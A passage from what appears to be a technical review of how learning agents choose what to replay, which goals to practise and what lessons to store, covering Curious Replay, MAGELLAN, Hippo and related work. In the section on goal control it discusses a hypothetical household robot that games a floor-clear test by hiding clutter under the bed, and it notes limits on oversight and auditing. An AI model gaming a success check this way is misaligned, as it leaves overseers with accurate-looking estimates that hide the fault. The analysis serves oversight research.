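| Uniform | 370,000 | 14.5% |
| Count term only | 220,000 | 16.2% |
| Loss term only | 180,000 | 17.3% |
| Both terms | 50,000 | 19.4% |

The count term accounts for part of the gain by itself, even though it contains no information about what the agent predicts well or badly. Some of the benefit therefore comes from making sure the agent studies new data at all, which requires keeping counts but no model of its own errors.

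Later agents have passed these scores by a wide margin. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 35.6% after a million steps on Craftax-Classic, a faster version of the game, where human experts score 50.5%. Its world model can copy parts of the previous image instead of generating everything afresh, which makes objects less likely to vanish or turn into something else in imagined sequences. The agent in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) had already passed humans on the total reward collected in a million steps, with 67.4% of the maximum compared with 65.0% for humans. Total reward is an easier measure because it doesn't favour breadth.

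The agent in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) scored 58.1% after ten million steps, the first result above human experts. DreamerV3 scored between 34.9% and 39.6% after the same number of steps. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), an agent trained for ten billion steps completed almost every achievement in each episode. It collected a diamond in 35.0% of episodes, compared with 12% for human experts, although it had the advantage of reading the game's state as symbols instead of images.

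These later gains came mainly from better world models and more training. The results tables in Kim and colleagues and in Burchi and Timofte don't include Curious Replay, so they don't show whether it would still help a stronger agent. Burchi and Timofte found that DreamerV3's compressed representation of a scene lost details such as diamonds and arrows, much like the missing ball. They fixed this by letting the model keep more information about where things are. Replay alone may not fix such a fault, because a model that cannot represent a diamond could keep making large errors on the same memories however often it trains on them.

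### Forgetting, noise and stable tasks

An agent that concentrates on new or difficult memories might forget what it learned earlier. Kauvar and colleagues tested this by adding the ball at step 500,000 and removing it at step 1.5 million, then checking how well the world model predicted recorded scenes containing a ball. They found no sign of forgetting with either uniform sampling or Curious Replay. When they emptied the buffer as the ball disappeared, prediction errors rose sharply, so the test could detect forgetting.

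They also tested the policy on five movement tasks by changing the background image after a million steps and restoring it after two million. Shortly after the original background returned, the agents with Curious Replay scored about the same as the others or better. In the walking task, for example, they scored 954 and the others scored 948. A new agent scored 195 after the same number of steps, so the experienced agents had kept most of the skill. However, the buffer in these tests was large enough to hold old experiences, and an agent with less storage would have to delete some.

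The white-noise problem could in principle affect replay as well as exploration. When a walking agent saw a different random background image at every step, Curious Replay did as well as uniform sampling over five runs. The team argues that replay is less vulnerable because the agent is fitting a model to experiences it already has, whereas a curious policy can keep returning to the noise and collecting more of it.

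The test leaves out the harder case where only one part of the environment is noisy. Every memory contained a random background, so all of them were unpredictable in much the same way, and the loss term gave little basis for favouring some over others. If the noise were confined to one part, memories from there could keep a high loss and take up a growing share of training. Schaul and colleagues raise the same concern about TD errors and suggest using the change in a transition's error since its last replay, a form of learning progress. In their preliminary experiments this did no better than the error itself, possibly because the environments contained little randomness.

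The results on unchanging tasks were mixed. Across 20 standard movement tasks, DreamerV3 averaged 734.8 with Curious Replay and 739.6 without it, while DreamerV2 averaged 643.6 with it and 715.7 without it. The effect on DreamerV3 varied widely between tasks. Its score for making a four-legged body walk rose from 353 to 751, while its score for swinging up a pole when rewards were rare fell from 793 to 346.

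The pole task is one where Curious Replay had helped DreamerV2 recover from a restriction. Without a restriction, DreamerV2 scored 329 with Curious Replay and 723 without it. But in the background test, before the image changed, DreamerV2 had scored 787 on the same task with Curious Replay. Each version had only two or three runs, so a single failed run could account for much of the difference. Still, both versions of Dreamer did worse with Curious Replay, which suggests a real weakness when rewards are rare, perhaps because the few rewarded memories are easy to predict and the agent seldom replays them.

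### What the sampling logs explain

Curious Replay keeps a count, a recent loss and a priority for every memory, which gives researchers a record of what the agent has been studying. Kauvar and colleagues used such records to investigate the gains in Crafter. They followed a chain of achievements in which the agent needs wood to make a wooden pickaxe, the pickaxe to collect stone, stone to make a better pickaxe, and the better pickaxe to collect iron. For each item, they measured how often the agent sampled or trained on memories in which it was holding that item:

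| Item held | Sampling rate, DreamerV2 (uniform = 1) | Training count, DreamerV3 (uniform = 1) | Steps to 1% success, DreamerV3 with uniform replay | Steps to 1% success, DreamerV3 with Curious Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 1.2 | 1.1 | 500 | 500 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1.7 | 1.9 | 42,000 | 26,000 |
| Stone | 1.9 | 5.5 | 110,000 | 43,000 |
| Stone pickaxe | 2.6 | 4.6 | 745,000 | 244,000 |
| Iron | 3.1 | 6.2 | 973,000 | 710,000 |

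The agent generally studied later items in the chain more intensively, and it reached them sooner than with uniform replay. This fits the team's explanation that each discovery opens a new phase of the game and Curious Replay trains the model on that phase before the few relevant memories get lost among the rest.

The logs don't prove the explanation, because the training counts come from shortly after the agent first found each item, when the formula would make any new memory more likely to be sampled, whatever it contained. By the time DreamerV3 was succeeding in 1% of episodes, its sampling rates for the same items were only 1.0 to 1.2 times the uniform rate. A stronger test would compare memories of iron with equally recent memories of ordinary events, or withhold the iron memories and check whether progress slows.

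Kauvar and colleagues used the logs to explain an improvement they had already measured. They did not test whether the logs help people predict the agent's behaviour, or whether editing the priorities can steer it. The priorities govern what the agent studies but don't show what it learns. Like the playroom agent's maps, they also don't show why the model's errors are high.

An overseer could stop the agent from training on a memory again by setting its priority to zero, but this would not remove what the agent had already learned from it. Selective replay also complicates audits, because the contents of the buffer no longer match the data that shaped the agent.

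Replay counts could also guide how the agent explores. Schaul and colleagues point out that the number of times an agent replays a transition roughly indicates how useful it was, and they suggest using these counts to adjust, for instance, how often the agent acts at random. The agent's choice of what to replay would then influence which new experiences it collects, and an overseer would need to track both to understand how the agent's training data came about.

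### Gain and need in the hippocampus

Experience replay drew on research into sleep, according to Stanford HAI. The hippocampus reactivates patterns of activity from earlier experiences, and neuroscientists think this strengthens memories. Schaul and colleagues cite rodent studies in which the brain appeared to replay experiences more often when they were associated with reward or with large TD errors.

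In 2018 the neuroscientists Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a more complete rule. *Modelling the Control of Offline Processing with Reinforcement Learning* (Spens, Burgess and Behrens, 2025) summarises it as replaying memories in order of how much they would improve decisions. Mattar and Daw calculate a memory's utility by multiplying its gain by its need. Gain is how much the animal's choices in a situation would improve after replaying the memory. Need is how often the animal can expect to be in that situation again, with sooner visits counting for more. A memory with a gain of 10 and a need of 0.01 has a utility of 0.1. One with a gain of 1 and a need of 0.5 has a utility of 0.5, so it should be replayed first even though the animal would learn less from it.

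*Improving Experience Replay with Successor Representation* (2021) applies this idea to artificial agents and argues that a memory with low need should get a low priority even if its TD error is large. The successor representation is a learned forecast of how often the agent will visit each state. Because those visits depend on the agent's own policy, the forecast is also a self-model, but it predicts where the agent will go instead of recording its errors. Such predictions could be useful to an overseer as well as to the agent.

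Curious Replay has no term for need. Kauvar and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be a poor fit for a task that requires accuracy about only a small part of the world. A delivery robot, for instance, could spend much of its training on a cluttered storeroom it never has to enter. But need is hard to estimate for an agent with no fixed task, like the one in the arena. Spens and colleagues point to later work in neuroscience where memories are valued for their long-term use in building a map of the environment, which is closer to what Curious Replay does.

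Kauvar and colleagues also suggest that their method could inform neuroscience, since it implies that animals should replay recent or surprising experiences more often. As support, they cite early recordings from the hippocampus of rats in environments of varying familiarity. Such a pattern alone would not distinguish their account from Mattar and Daw's, because recent experiences often come from places the animal will soon return to. A surprising event in a place the animal has no reason to revisit would be a better test, since Mattar and Daw's rule would give it low priority.

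### Learning how to use time offline

In the methods described so far, designers write the rule for choosing memories in advance. Spens and colleagues instead trained a "meta-controller", a second learning agent that decides what the first agent does offline. In each "wake" phase, the first agent takes a test and stores new experiences. In each "sleep" phase, the controller picks a sequence of "metacognitive actions", such as training the first agent on stored memories, updating a generative model from those memories, or training the first agent on new examples the generative model produces. The controller's reward is the first agent's score in the next wake phase.

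In one experiment, the system learned to recognise ten kinds of clothing in small images. Each wake phase added 200 images, and the controller then chose three offline actions. In one version, the new images covered all ten kinds. In the other, they covered only two kinds at a time, so training on them alone tended to erase what the system had learned about the other eight.

| Offline strategy | Accuracy, two kinds per wake phase | Accuracy, all ten kinds per wake phase |
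|---|---|---|
| Stored memories only | 17.1% | 41.1% |
| Generated examples only | 30.7% | 35.5% |
| Controller's choice | 30.7% | 41.1% |

The controller matched the better fixed strategy in each version. It learned to use real memories when they covered everything and to use generated examples when they didn't. Generated examples helped in the second case because the generative model could still produce images of clothing it had seen earlier. The paper plots the controller's training separately for the two versions, so the results don't establish that a single controller could recognise which situation it was in and switch.

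The system also learned which images were worth replaying. For a quarter of the candidates, it estimated how much accuracy on a small validation set would change if it left that image out. A simple model then predicted the value of the remaining images, and a selection rule balanced value against variety. Training on images chosen this way gave 43.8% accuracy, compared with 30.7% for random selection, 36.4% for the easiest images and 14.5% for the hardest.

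Difficulty can be a poor measure of how useful a memory is to replay. Spens and colleagues found that unusual images were less valuable than typical ones in the first round of replay but more valuable by the third. A rule that always favours large errors would therefore choose the wrong images in the early rounds. Curious Replay partly avoids this problem because its count term outweighs its loss term at first, so the model trains on each new memory several times before difficulty has much effect.

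A second experiment used a six-by-six maze in which one barrier moved between tests. The controller learned to update a world model of the maze and then train the navigating agent on simulated journeys. The agent reached its goal in 82.2% of attempts, compared with 16.1% when it trained only on the 50 journeys it had stored. Choosing which journeys to simulate by their estimated value raised the success rate to 87.1%. The most valuable journeys included those whose shortest route had just changed, which an agent in a changing world should study first. The world model can generate these journeys, so the agent does not need to have stored them.

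In the maze, the controller also received the world model's current accuracy as an input. This comes close to combining monitoring with control, but the controller could also succeed by memorising one good sequence of actions. Researchers could test whether it uses the accuracy input by giving it a false value and seeing whether its choices change.

The controller's decisions are easier to interpret than a million separate priorities. A person can follow a short plan such as "update the world model, then simulate", and a designer can remove an action from the controller's options. But the plan gives little indication of which features of the examples the system will learn. Spens and colleagues present the work as a simplified model of the brain, and caution that estimating each memory's value takes a lot of computation and that the conclusions about which memories are best to replay need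 more testing.

### Selective replay for language models

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from Schaul and colleagues' formula for prioritised replay and applies it to language models, including ones that also take images as input. Generating new answers takes a lot of computation, so reusing stored ones is attractive. But the model changes as it trains, and an old answer may no longer resemble anything it would write now. The "freshness" in the title refers to this ageing of stored experience.

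Schaul and colleagues had noticed a related problem in Atari games, where uniform sampling often picked transitions from a policy that was hundreds of thousands of updates out of date. Prioritised replay helped because newer transitions tended to have larger errors. They also considered an opposite adjustment, which would raise the priority of transitions the agent had not replayed for a long time, because their stored errors were outdated.

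How an agent should treat old memories depends on what it is learning from them. An old recording of a ball rolling across the arena is still good evidence about how balls move, so a world model can keep using it as long as the arena's physics stay the same. A language model's old answer may still be correct, but it is weaker evidence about the mistakes the current model makes.

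## Estimating one's own competence and choosing goals

Replay methods choose among experiences an agent already has. An agent that sets its own goals, which researchers call autotelic (from the Greek for "self" and "goal"), must also decide what to attempt next. A poor choice wastes practice on things the agent already does well or can never do. Some autotelic agents choose goals by estimating how their own competence is changing.

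### Why learning progress is a useful guide

An agent's competence at a goal *g* is the probability *P*ₜ(*g*) that its policy at time *t* achieves the goal. Its learning progress is the improvement it would make over the next *k* episodes of practice:

LP(*g*) = *P*ₜ₊ₖ(*g*) − *P*ₜ(*g*)

Nobody can measure how much an agent will improve, so most methods use its past progress instead, assuming that it will keep improving at roughly its recent rate.

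A common alternative is to choose goals of intermediate difficulty, since goals that always succeed or always fail teach little. But a middling success rate may reflect luck. Guesses at a coin flip succeed half the time however long an agent practises, so a difficulty rule can keep choosing them, just as error-seeking curiosity can. An agent that prefers novel goals may also work through an endless supply of impossible ones. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) favours learning progress because it avoids both problems and adapts to the agent without needing knowledge of the environment.

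*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) compares ways of choosing among 256 goals in Craftax, a game related to Crafter. Agents that chose goals by learning progress did better across the whole set than agents that chose at random or by intermediate difficulty.

Language models asked to pick their own goals do not necessarily choose this way. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), five models played an alchemy game with six potions, each with a hidden recipe of two or four ingredients. Players chose a potion and guessed its recipe 144 times, then took a surprise test on all six. The 175 people who had played the game explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept repeating one recipe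 that worked or performed poorly, and separate runs of the same model were much alike. Repeating a success is reasonable if the aim is to make potions, but it teaches the player nothing about the other recipes. The models in the main test have since been replaced by newer ones, but a check with OpenAI's later GPT-5.4 led to the same conclusions.

### How MAGELLAN estimates progress

Learning progress is hard to estimate when there are many goals. With 25,000 goals, testing each one once would take 25,000 episodes, and the agent might need new tests after every 1,000 episodes of training. Recording results only when the agent practises a goal requires no extra episodes, but it misses transfer, where practice at one goal improves performance at another. Experts can sort the goals into groups and pool the results, but this hides differences within each group and assumes no transfer between groups.

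Gaven and colleagues' system, MAGELLAN, learns to estimate competence from the wording of the goals. The agent is a small language model, Flan-T5, which reads a description of its surroundings and chooses actions. A second version of the same model reads the goal and the starting scene, and a small added network turns its internal representation into a probability of success, *C*(*g*). The program records each attempt as *r* = 1 for success or 0 for failure, and trains the estimator on the latest 5,000 attempts to minimise

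−[ *r* log *C*(*g*) + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *C*(*g*)) ]

An estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the agent succeeds and 2.3 if it fails, so confident mistakes lead to large corrections. Because the language model represents similar goals in similar ways, the result of one attempt also changes the estimates for related goals.

The program keeps the last 100 versions of the estimator. It asks the newest and the oldest for their estimates of the same goal and takes the size of the difference, called absolute learning progress:

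ALP(*g*) = | *C*_now(*g*) − *C*_old(*g*) |

This works even for goals that the agent has never tried. At first the agent chooses all its goals at random. The random share then falls to 20%, and the program draws the rest in proportion to ALP. With only four goals, the final rule might give these shares:

| Goal | Past estimate | Present estimate | ALP | Share by ALP alone | Share with 20% random choice |
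|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 49.2% | 44.3% |
| Mastered | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| Impossible | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Being forgotten | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 49.2% | 44.3% |

The four ALP values add up to 0.61, so the first goal gets 0.30/0.61, or 49.2%, of the practice allocated by ALP. The remaining fifth of the practice is allocated at random and divided equally among the four goals, so the first goal's share of all practice is 0.8 × 49.2% + 5% = 44.3%.

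If the program counted only improvements, the forgotten goal would get only the 5% share it receives from random choice, and the goal being learned would get 82.4%. Because the program uses the absolute value of the change, a decline also raises a goal's share, so the agent practises it again. Once the agent's performance has been steady long enough for the old and new estimates to agree, the goal's share falls back to 5%.

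Random choice matters because a goal that the agent has not yet learned can look just like an impossible one. The agent's past and present estimates of its competence may be zero for both. It can tell them apart only through a lucky attempt or progress at a related goal.

### Tests in Little-Zoo

MAGELLAN was tested in Little-Zoo, a text environment where each goal combines an instruction with a set of objects. To grow a lion, for example, the agent has to water a seed, feed the plant to a baby herbivore and feed the grown herbivore to the lion cub. This takes at least ten actions, and the agent is allowed fifteen. The goal is impossible if the scene lacks water. In the main set of 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, 16% involved grasping an object, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% growing a carnivore.

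Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with four established ways of estimating ALP:

| Method | Source of its competence estimates | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Eval-ALP | Regular tests of every goal | Very costly |
| EK-Eval-ALP | Regular tests of goals sampled from expert-defined groups | Costly and needs expert knowledge |
| Online-ALP | Past attempts at the same goal | Misses transfer |
| EK-Online-ALP | Past attempts at any goal in the same expert-defined group | Needs expert knowledge |

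The experts put each of the four kinds of achievable goal in its own group and all the impossible goals in a fifth, so the "EK" methods did not have to learn which goals were achievable.

In the main training test, the agents practised for 500,000 episodes, with eight runs per method. Both methods that relied on regular tests required too much computation to include, so the team added an agent that chose goals uniformly at random. The agent reached at least 90% success in every category with MAGELLAN, but not with Online-ALP or random choice. According to the paper's abstract, only MAGELLAN achieved full mastery, though this is true only among methods without expert groups. EK-Online-ALP, which used such groups, learned faster. Its random choices picked a group first, so one in five was a carnivore goal, compared with about one in a thousand of MAGELLAN's random choices.

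The team also tested the estimates on goals that had not appeared in training. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and actual success rates:

| Category | MAGELLAN | Online-ALP | EK-Online-ALP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

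Online-ALP gives every untried goal an estimate of zero, so its error on those goals equals the agent's success rate. It has no error on carnivores because the agents trained with it never learned to grow them. MAGELLAN did almost as well as the expert groups, but both overestimated how well the agent would handle new carnivore goals.

To test adaptation, the researchers stopped one MAGELLAN training run at ten points, replaced every goal with an unseen one, and continued training for 50,000 episodes with each method. After the first 50,000 episodes of the original run, the agent had mastered grasping and growing plants but was not progressing on anything else. MAGELLAN had no advantage here, and the expert groups led the agent to new learnable goals soonest. After 150,000 episodes, the agent was partway through learning to grow carnivores. MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar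 to the old ones, so the agent continued learning, and MAGELLAN matched the expert groups and beat the other methods. At later points, switching to Online-ALP or random choice made the agent worse, and it did not recover within the 50,000 episodes.

These results show that estimates can carry over to new combinations of familiar objects and instructions, but the replacement goals came from the same categories, so adaptation to new kinds of task was not tested. The main test also understates the difficulty posed by impossible goals. They make up 92% of Little-Zoo's full set of about 20 million goals, but the test used a smaller share because random exploration was finding learnable goals too slowly for the available computing budget.

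### Goals that prepare the agent for other goals

Learning progress measures improvement on each goal separately, although some goals are worth practising mainly because they help with others. Pappalardo and colleagues show that choosing the goal with the greatest expected progress is optimal when all goals are equally important, practising one does not immediately affect performance at another, and practice does not change how much the agent can learn later. Agents that use one network for all their goals generally violate at least the second condition.

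Their method asks a language model, before training starts, which goals are likely to help with which others. It then scores each goal roughly as

progress × (importance + α × expected benefit to other goals)

where α sets how much the indirect benefit counts. The language model also judges which skills suggest that the agent is ready to attempt a goal at which it has never succeeded. A tenth of the choices go to goals that look ready in this way.

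In one set of experiments, only a single target goal counted. The table shows average success over five runs after about 1.5 billion steps:

| Target | Practising only the target | Learning progress alone | With the language model's judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 0% | 2% | 44% |
| Collect 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 0% | 79% |

The gap arose partly because the comparison gave importance only to the target, so the ordinary method had no basis for preferring one preparatory goal over another. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended with similar success, though the new one got there faster. When all 256 goals counted equally, the two methods also did equally well if the agent could use only basic actions. When it could use skills it had already learned, average success was 31.3% with the language model's judgements and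 25.5% without.

*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built around this kind of reuse. A language model breaks a goal into smaller ones, and a small network carries them out. An estimator much like MAGELLAN's predicts the network's probability of success at each skill, and the program offers the skill to the language model with that probability. Every skill has a minimum chance of being offered. Otherwise, a low estimate could keep the agent from ever practising a skill and improving at it, so the estimate would stay low.

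After 250,000 steps in a version of Crafter, the agent collected four pieces of wood in 91% of attempts, although it had trained only on collecting wood once. The best of three other methods managed 55%. But the agent made a wooden pickaxe in 47% of attempts, compared with 75% for a language model that chose every basic action itself. All the methods used MAGELLAN to choose their training goals, so the comparison tests the reuse of skills, not the choice of goals.

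Most methods measure an agent's progress by its immediate performance, but some agents improve quickly after a few tries at a task. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests, as future work, measuring progress after this short period of adaptation.

### How much of its learning an agent should manage

MAGELLAN lets the agent choose which goal to practise, but people wrote the formula it uses to choose. Liu and van der Schaar argue that lasting self-improvement requires agents to take over more of the process. They divide this process into three parts. Metacognitive knowledge covers the agent's abilities, the demands of each task and the merits of different ways of learning. Planning means using this knowledge to decide what to learn and how. Evaluation means checking whether the plan worked and revising it. Liu and van der Schaar call the process intrinsic if the agent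 makes these decisions while it learns, and extrinsic if a fixed procedure that people designed determines them.

Their main argument is that fixed procedures stop working as circumstances change. A method that suits mathematics may be useless for physical skills. An agent can also outgrow its training method. For example, if it learns to write solutions it cannot reliably check, it gains less from marking its own work.

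They support this with case studies. STaR trains a language model on its own reasoning when that reasoning leads to a correct answer, but it does not track what the model can do, and it needs known answers. Voyager, a Minecraft agent, did better with tasks it chose itself than with a curriculum designed by experts, but its way of learning stays the same.

These systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of intrinsic decisions, and Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that their hypothesis needs systematic study. Gaven and colleagues' results support only part of it. Estimating its own competence helped the agent more than recording past results did, but human knowledge of the goal groups helped it learn even faster. Liu and van der Schaar also note that language models assess themselves unreliably. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) still describes this kind of monitoring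 as a gap in the design of language agents.

Liu and van der Schaar do not want agents to manage all of their own learning, because an agent left alone might have misaligned values or get stuck in unproductive learning. But people cannot supervise every decision a fast-learning agent makes. One possible compromise is for people to set objectives and limits and let the agent manage its learning within them, which is close to how MAGELLAN works. Another is to divide the decisions according to what people and agents each do well. People could also hand over decisions gradually as the agent becomes more capable, trustworthy and transparent. Until robust monitoring exists, Liu and van der Schaar would confine trial-and-error learning to closed test environments (sandboxes).

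### What competence estimates show an observer

An overseer can use MAGELLAN's estimates to list what the agent can probably do, what it is learning and what it is forgetting. This takes both the past and present estimates, because ALP is the same for a goal whose estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.5 as for one whose estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.6. As with the playroom agent's maps, the overseer can calculate the exact odds of the next choice from these numbers and the share of choices made at random, but can tell little about later choices.

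The estimator's internal representations help explain its estimates. Gaven and colleagues mapped them in two dimensions, placing goals with similar representations close together. Before training, the maps had no clear structure. After the agent mastered grasping, the plant goals clustered next to the area of high estimated success, which hinted that the agent would learn them next. By the end of training, the impossible goals had separated partly according to what was missing, with one cluster for scenes without water and another for scenes without plants. An observer could therefore partly see why an estimate was low, which the playroom agent's maps and Curious Replay's priorities do not show.

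The researchers could interpret the clusters because they already knew the categories and coloured the points by category. With less familiar goals, people might struggle to tell what a cluster meant. The researchers did not test whether the maps help people predict the agent's choices.

A low estimate can also result from the agent's lack of mastery, even when the goal is achievable. Some achievable carnivore goals were classed as impossible, probably because the agent had not fully mastered them. In a variant where the policy and the estimator shared trainable weights, the agent never mastered carnivore goals and the estimator classed them as impossible.

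In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten language models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, using a design similar to MAGELLAN's. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on unseen topics was 0.73, compared with 0.04 when untrained models stated their confidence in words.

However, on questions unlike those in training, the predictions tracked the models' consistency more closely than their accuracy. Consistency runs from 0, when a model favours no answer, to 1, when it always gives the same one. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three answers 0.01. Its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is about 0.88, so an estimator that tracks consistency would greatly overestimate its competence.

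If the same thing happened in an agent that chooses its own goals, an unfamiliar goal at which it always failed in the same way could look mastered. The agent's competence estimate would be high and steady, so ALP would be near zero and the agent would try the goal only at random. MAGELLAN is partly protected because it keeps learning from those random attempts. Its overestimates for new carnivore goals resemble the pattern Yax and colleagues found, but nobody has shown that the two have the same cause.

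### What control remains with whoever defines the goals

In Little-Zoo, people define the instructions, the starting scenes and the test for success. The agent cannot choose a goal outside this set, however much it might learn from one. Designers can also change how random the choice of goals is or, as in Pappalardo and colleagues' method, give some goals more weight. Because the language model in that method makes its judgements before training, people could read and correct them before they affect the agent. In HERAKLES, an overseer could remove a skill from the options offered to the language model.

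Removing a goal does not always prevent the agent from learning the skill. If designers deleted every instruction to grow a herbivore, the agent could still learn to grow one as a step towards growing a lion. They would have to remove the carnivore goals too. In a larger environment such dependencies could be hard to find, and no one could check 20 million goals one by one.

Control also depends on the test for success. Suppose a household robot has the goal of tidying a room, but the test checks only that the floor is clear. The robot could make rapid progress by pushing everything under the bed. Its competence estimate would be accurate by that test, and its learning progress would lead it to practise the trick more. An overseer who saw only the estimates would see no sign of a problem.

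Designers have less control when agents invent their own goals, as Voyager does. Liu and van der Schaar describe other systems that write new tasks as program code, and point out that accurate feedback on such tasks is hard to obtain because nobody has prepared a reliable test of success. Carta and colleagues see automatic goal generation as a promising next step for HERAKLES, whose designers currently supply both the goals and the tests.

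## Language agents that write and reread accounts of their own attempts

A competence estimate can show that an agent often fails at a goal, but not what it did wrong. A language agent can write an account of its mistakes and reread it later. Reflexion and Generative Agents established this practice in 2023. Newer agents apply lessons from one task to others, and some train on what they have written.

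### From an attempt to a lesson

A program records an agent's attempt at a task, and the model writes a retrospective account of it. The program stores this account or merges it with older lessons, then retrieves whatever seems relevant to a later task. The agent acts with the retrieved text in its input. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so any improvement has to come from the added text.

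In one example from *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to create a private project and add two people to it on a copy of GitLab, a website for sharing code. A link labelled "Invite team members and collaborators" looked right but only opened a help page, and the agent succeeded in one of eight attempts. It then stored a lesson that the link leads to documentation. On each of four similar tasks, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts when it had the lesson and in none when it had no memory.

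A single attempt is weak evidence for a lesson, because a good plan can fail through poor execution and a bad one can succeed by luck. Song and colleagues' system, Hippo, therefore makes eight attempts at each task. The model that made the attempts then labels each one a failure, a genuine success or a lucky success. It writes a short reflection on every failure and lucky success, compares all eight attempts and drafts one lesson, including when to use it. It compares the draft with similar lessons in memory, adds what is new and deletes what the new text replaces. When a new task arrives, the program finds the five most similar lessons and the agent picks the ones that apply.

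Lessons helped more when they came from tasks with both successful and failed attempts to compare. Lessons from tasks where all eight attempts had failed raised success on later tasks by only 3.3 percentage points, compared with 13.0 points when most had failed and 23.0 when most had succeeded.

The team tested Hippo on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real software problems. They compared it with ReasoningBank, an earlier system that adds new lessons without merging or deleting old ones:

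| Model | WebArena: no memory | WebArena: ReasoningBank | WebArena: Hippo | SWE-bench: no memory | SWE-bench: ReasoningBank | SWE-bench: Hippo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.2% | 64.4% | 72.9% | 81.5% | 82.5% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 39.0% | 39.8% | 46.4% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35.8% | 37.3% | 43.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 76.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.8% | 34.6% | 42.5% | 62.6% | 62.8% | 70.7% |

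The SWE-bench results are the stronger evidence. On WebArena, the judge saw the correct answers, and its diagnoses could pass details from them into the lessons. ReasoningBank also had the correct answers, but an agent in practical use normally wouldn't. On SWE-bench, the judge saw only the problem, the attempt and the proposed fix, and Hippo still gained seven or eight points with every model.

Song and colleagues argue that a memory system should also have to outperform retrying. On four of the WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory succeeded in 64.3% of attempts and solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Hippo averaged 71.8% per attempt on the same sites. Retrying therefore does about as well as memory if someone can recognise a correct answer, but memory is more useful when the first attempt has to work.

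### Lessons for a robot

Written lessons can also improve physical skills. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), Yao, Zou and colleagues describe SimplEvo, a system in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controls simulated two-armed robots. The model uses camera images to choose target positions for the robot's hands. It first reviews one demonstration and writes an outline of the task's stages. It then practises on up to 15 training scenes, and after each one it rewrites a separate memory of at most 32 kilobytes, covering how to do the task, how to tell when it is finished and how to recover from mistakes. The researchers freeze this memory before testing.

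On the 510 test scenes of the EBench benchmark, the model succeeded 46.7% of the time with only the outline and 81.7% with both the outline and the lessons. The best policy trained specifically for robot control scored 61.4%. On the tasks that needed the most precision, the lessons raised success from 11.3% to 82.5%.

The model did not simply replay the positions stored in memory from earlier attempts. In the median test episode, only 11% of its movement targets came within a centimetre of any stored position. It also learned a good deal without feedback on whether its practice attempts had succeeded. Across eight tasks, withholding that feedback lowered success during practice from 73.8% to 65.0%.

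### When remembering more makes an agent worse

An agent that keeps adding lessons can end up performing worse than one with no memory. Song and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol work through a long sequence of software tasks and tested it at intervals. With the memory system ReasoningBank, the agent at first did better than it did without memory, but eventually did worse. After 400 tasks, ReasoningBank held 665 lessons, while Hippo, another memory system, held 83. The agent solved 82% of a fixed set of unseen tasks with Hippo, but 66% with a version of Hippo that could only add lessons. The team suggests that new entries may crowd out useful older ones, and that the agent may keep retrieving flawed lessons.

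When the model had complete freedom to revise its memory, including rewriting and merging existing lessons directly, its success rate on WebArena fell to 54.6%, about ten points below that of the agent without memory. Hippo's narrower rule, which keeps a lesson's wording unchanged until a new lesson replaces it, worked better.

The right amount of memory may also depend on the model. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports on a system that IBM uses in its products. After each attempt, a model writes one to three short lessons. The system merges near-duplicates into guidelines and records how many lessons support each guideline. The team tested it on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments.

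DeepSeek-V3.2, a fairly strong model on these tasks, improved with more guidelines. It completed 79.8% of tasks without guidelines, 82.7% with a summary of 12 and 89.3% with all 191. Most of the 191 came from a single lesson each, so a short summary would have left out many details that applied only in particular situations. The weaker gpt-oss-120b did better with a selection of its own guidelines than with the full set. It completed 39.9% of tasks without guidelines, 51.2% with all 199 and 55.4% with about 29.

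The gap between 51.2% and 55.4% is about seven tasks, and Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than five as noise. They also compared the settings on the test tasks themselves, which favours any setting that did well by chance. Another fairly weak model, Gemma 4 31B, gained almost nothing from its full set of guidelines and did worse with a very small set. The evidence that weaker models need less memory therefore comes mainly from gpt-oss-120b, and even that model did much better with all its guidelines than with none.

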